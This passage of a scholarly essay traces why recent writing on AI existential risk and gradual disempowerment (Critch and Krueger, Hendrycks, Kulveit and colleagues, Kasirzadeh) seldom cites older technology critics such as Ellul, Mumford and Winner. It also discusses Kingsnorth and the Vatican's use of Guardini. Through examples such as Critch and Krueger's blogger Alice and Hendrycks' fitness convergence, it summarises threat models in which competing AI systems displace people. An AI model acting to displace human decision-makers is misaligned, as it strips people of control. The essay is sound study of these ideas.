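| Critch and Krueger | Wiener, Joy | Computer science, game theory, studies of accidents |
| *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* | Butler, Wiener | Systems theory, risk analysis, AI ethics |

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* and Christiano's *What failure looks like* have no reference lists, and neither essay builds on any of the seven older critics. Alexander's acknowledged sources include Ginsberg, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. In his chapter on competing AI systems in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues from wages, capital and population growth, much as the economist Thomas Malthus did.

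Butler and Wiener are the exceptions, and AI researchers could easily have come across both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses them in *Human Compatible* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues, Hendrycks, and Kasirzadeh all cite. Critch and Krueger's references include a talk from about 1951 in which Alan Turing said that machines might one day take control as they do in Butler's *Erewhon*.

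Butler and Wiener both wrote about machines that might outdo their makers. Ellul, Mumford and Winner wrote mainly about whole societies, and Ellul mocked the idea of a thinking machine. Researchers looking for predecessors on intelligent machines would therefore find Butler and Wiener and could easily miss the other three. This is an inference from the names in the lists, which include no reasons for the choices.

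### Training in other fields

The recent writers mostly learned their methods from computing, economics and evolutionary theory, and their sources reflect this. About a third of the 87 references in Hendrycks concern evolution. He argues that if AI systems can edit their own values, those that value anything besides their own spread will lose to those that don't, which he calls "fitness convergence". Ellul similarly thought efficiency displaced every other value, but Hendrycks reaches his conclusion without drawing on Ellul.

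Critch and Krueger describe Alice, a businesswoman who starts a blog to share news about her trade. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in getting pages to the top of Google's results, so she lets such a firm choose her layout. When she still falls behind, she lets it write the headlines, and eventually everything. A student of Winner would recognise this as drift. Critch and Krueger use game theory to analyse whether there is any role in which nobody would gain by replacing the human.

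They also suggest why computer scientists might not have looked for critics of technology. In their preface, they say the field has had no culture of discussing in its publications the harm a new technology might do. They add that science fiction first popularised the idea of AI causing human extinction, which put some academics off the subject.

The writers' training explains the absence of Ellul and Mumford fairly well, but not why writers who use economics leave out Olson, or Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Merton's "obliteration by incorporation" may explain these omissions. Students now learn about free riders and overused commons from textbooks, so an author can use the ideas without thinking of the people who introduced them. Critch and Krueger cite a study of the Montreal Protocol as a public good that countries provide voluntarily, which is Olson's subject.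 But incorporation can't explain the absence of Ellul, whose "technique" never became an ordinary term in economics or computing.

Kasirzadeh is a philosopher and also leaves Ellul out, so a technical education can't be the whole explanation. She describes another division, in which researchers who study the social and ethical harms of AI use different frameworks from those who study catastrophes. Much of the older critique survived in the first group. Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", for example, is a standard reference in technology ethics, but someone who read only about catastrophes could easily miss it. Kasirzadeh cites both groups and argues against studying the two kinds of harm separately.

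### Reasons to avoid the critics

Other explanations assume that writers on AI risk knew the older critics and had some reason not to cite them. The reasons are real, but nothing these writers have published shows that they acted on them, so each of these explanations is conjecture.

One possible reason is that the critics offered no clear mechanism and no remedy. Even Ellul's translator conceded the lack of a clear mechanism, and Heystee rewrote many of Ellul's claims because their style did not suit the discussion among Bostrom and his peers. But McLuhan's claims about printing are at least as hard to test, and Kulveit and colleagues cite him. They also admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so they could hardly dismiss Ellul for lacking one.

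Another possible explanation is that universities had turned against technological determinism by the 1990s. Dafoe's survey of journals in technology studies supports this. Lecturers who considered Ellul discredited would have had little reason to teach him. But if that were the main cause, AI writers would probably have cited the sociologists who replaced him, and none of the four reference lists includes Pinch or Bijker. The absence of both sides suggests that most AI writers didn't follow the dispute. Dafoe did, and defending a form of determinism didn't keep him out of the field. He went on to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

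Some AI writers may have disliked the critics' pessimism. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Alexander calls himself a transhumanist in *Meditations on Moloch*. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, so a book about the harm technology has done to humanity may not appeal to them. But Kurzweil had equally high hopes for technology, and he reprinted Kaczynski. Researchers also quote Wiener despite his pessimism about machines. Kasirzadeh also cites *World Dynamics* (1971), in which the engineer Jay Forrester used a computer model to ask whether industrial growth would end in collapse.

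Kaczynski's crimes might also have made Ellul awkward to cite. Joy thought Kaczynski's name mattered enough to keep it from his friends at first. But Critch and Krueger list Joy's essay, which quotes Kaczynski at length, and embarrassment can't explain the absence of Winner or Marcuse, whom few people associate with the bombings.

### How independent the recent argument is

The simplest explanation is that recent writers reached their conclusions without the older critics. They cite other sources for the main steps of their arguments, such as Tilly on the state, Korinek and Stiglitz on wages, and Lewontin on natural selection, and those sources are enough to explain the conclusions.

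The newer work is harder to describe as completely independent of the older critics, because its citations show two indirect links to them. One is through Dafoe. Kulveit and colleagues quote the claim, from his later work with MacInnes and Garfinkel, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This closely resembles what Ellul argued in 1954. Dafoe's explanation differs from Ellul's, but he had surveyed the debate about technological determinism before he developed it.

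The other link is David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 report with Critch and co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others in 2025. The report's bibliography includes Wiener's 1960 article and Joy's essay. Joy quotes Kaczynski, who drew on Ellul, but the essay contains little of Ellul's own thinking. An entry in a long bibliography shows very little about what shaped an argument, and Critch, rather than Krueger, may have added these two.

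The recent writers therefore probably worked out most of their argument independently, helped by their training and an interest in intelligent machines, and picked up a little of the older discussion second-hand. Most of them are alive and several answer comments online, so anyone who wants better evidence could ask them when they first heard of Ellul.

### Writers who have joined the two

Since 2023 a few people have connected the two literatures. Heystee used Ellul's account to criticise Bostrom and the Center for AI Safety. In 2026 Jedlička drew on Winner and Dafoe to criticise Kasirzadeh and the 2025 paper, and complained that both use history and the social sciences only superficially.

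Paul Kingsnorth has reached many more readers. He is an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021. *Against the Machine* (2025) takes much of its picture of modern society from Mumford and Ellul. The "Machine" of the title includes the state, the market and the habits of mind that serve them, as well as actual machines. Kingsnorth treats AI as the latest stage of a long process that has separated people from nature, place and God. He has also written openly about Kaczynski, whose name puts off some writers. In his 2013 essay "Dark Ecology" he wrote that he was reading Kaczynski and worried that it might change his life, though he rejected the violence.

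Kingsnorth mainly recommends self-restraint. A family can decide which devices to refuse, and people who want to go further can leave most modern technology behind. This is a serious answer to the change in people's wants that Winner described, since a family that has lived without a device can tell what it misses. Self-restraint helps much less against competition, because an exporter who gives up AI may lose his customers, even if a novelist can give up a smartphone and go on writing.

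The Vatican has drawn on Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born German priest and philosopher. In letters from Lake Como in the 1920s, he compared a sailing boat with an ocean liner. A sailor has to work with the wind and waves, but passengers on a liner eat and dance as if they were in a city. He thought technology gave people power while cutting them off from the things they had power over. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), he added that people had never learned to use this power well. Pope Francis quoted that book repeatedly in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 letter on the environment, which blames much of the damage on a "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating everything as material to control.

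Francis applied Guardini to AI in his message for World Communications Day in 2024. He recalled Guardini's advice not to reject the new in order to save a beautiful world that was bound to disappear, but to take part in the change while watching for whatever was inhuman in it. *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on AI from two Vatican departments, warns that AI can leave workers with fewer skills and put them under automated surveillance. It also quotes a sentence from the 1940s in which the French novelist Georges Bernanos expressed fear of a growing number of people trained since childhood "to desire only what machines can give", an idea close to Winner's reverse adaptation.

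Guardini is less fatalistic than Ellul, which makes him more useful to an institution that wants to give advice. But like Ellul, he is weak on competition. A company whose directors have learned to use power responsibly may still lose to one whose directors haven't. Francis partly dealt with this at the G7 summit in June 2024, when he asked governments to ban autonomous weapons. Such a ban would bind rivals at the same time, as Hardin and Olson would advise.

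These writers share a religious tradition. Ellul was a Protestant, and Heystee cites the Canadian philosopher George Grant, who thought that understanding technological society required examining its origins in Western Christianity. Christian readers stayed interested in Ellul after many sociologists lost interest. If most AI researchers don't read theology, they would have had one fewer chance to come across him. That too is conjecture, though it has some support from who wrote the recent combined works and what sources they used.

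### What each side was missing

Critch and Krueger's story of Alice illustrates an idea the older critics lacked, program equilibrium, in which nobody gains by replacing a player's whole decision-making program with another. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Critch and Krueger suggest that people may fail the test of program equilibrium because they are slower than software, make worse decisions, or can't prove they are trustworthy by showing their records, as a program can.

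Ellul nearly always describes people changing their strategy, as his pilots and factory workers do. Alice also adapts at first, accepting a new layout and new headlines, but then she has no role left. Ellul could describe that last step only as a transfer to another task. The older critics also rarely asked how much a person or country would lose by refusing a method, which is the difference between a harmless refusal, such as a family's, and one that ruins whoever makes it.

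The recent writers paid less attention to how the blog's purpose had changed. Alice began it to tell people about her trade. By the time she chose the firm's headlines, she was already using it to climb the search rankings, and she might have defended that as what a blog is for. Her aim had changed before anyone replaced her. Critch and Krueger's test would not detect this, because it only checks whether Alice keeps her role. Hendrycks comes closer when he warns that people who rely on AI companions may lose the ability to deal with other people's flaws and needs. Winner could have given him a general account of how such adjustments happen and why people defend them afterwards.

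The older critics had also worked longer on the question of who decides. Winner asked which people a technical dispute leaves out, while *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly treats humanity as one party that may lose influence. That wording can hide how little influence many people have to lose. The paper suggests that research into "ecosystem alignment" could borrow from institutional economics. Ostrom's principles, which come from that field, would give such research a practical starting point. For example, researchers could ask whether the people affected by an automated system can help change its rules, and whether those who monitor it answer to them.
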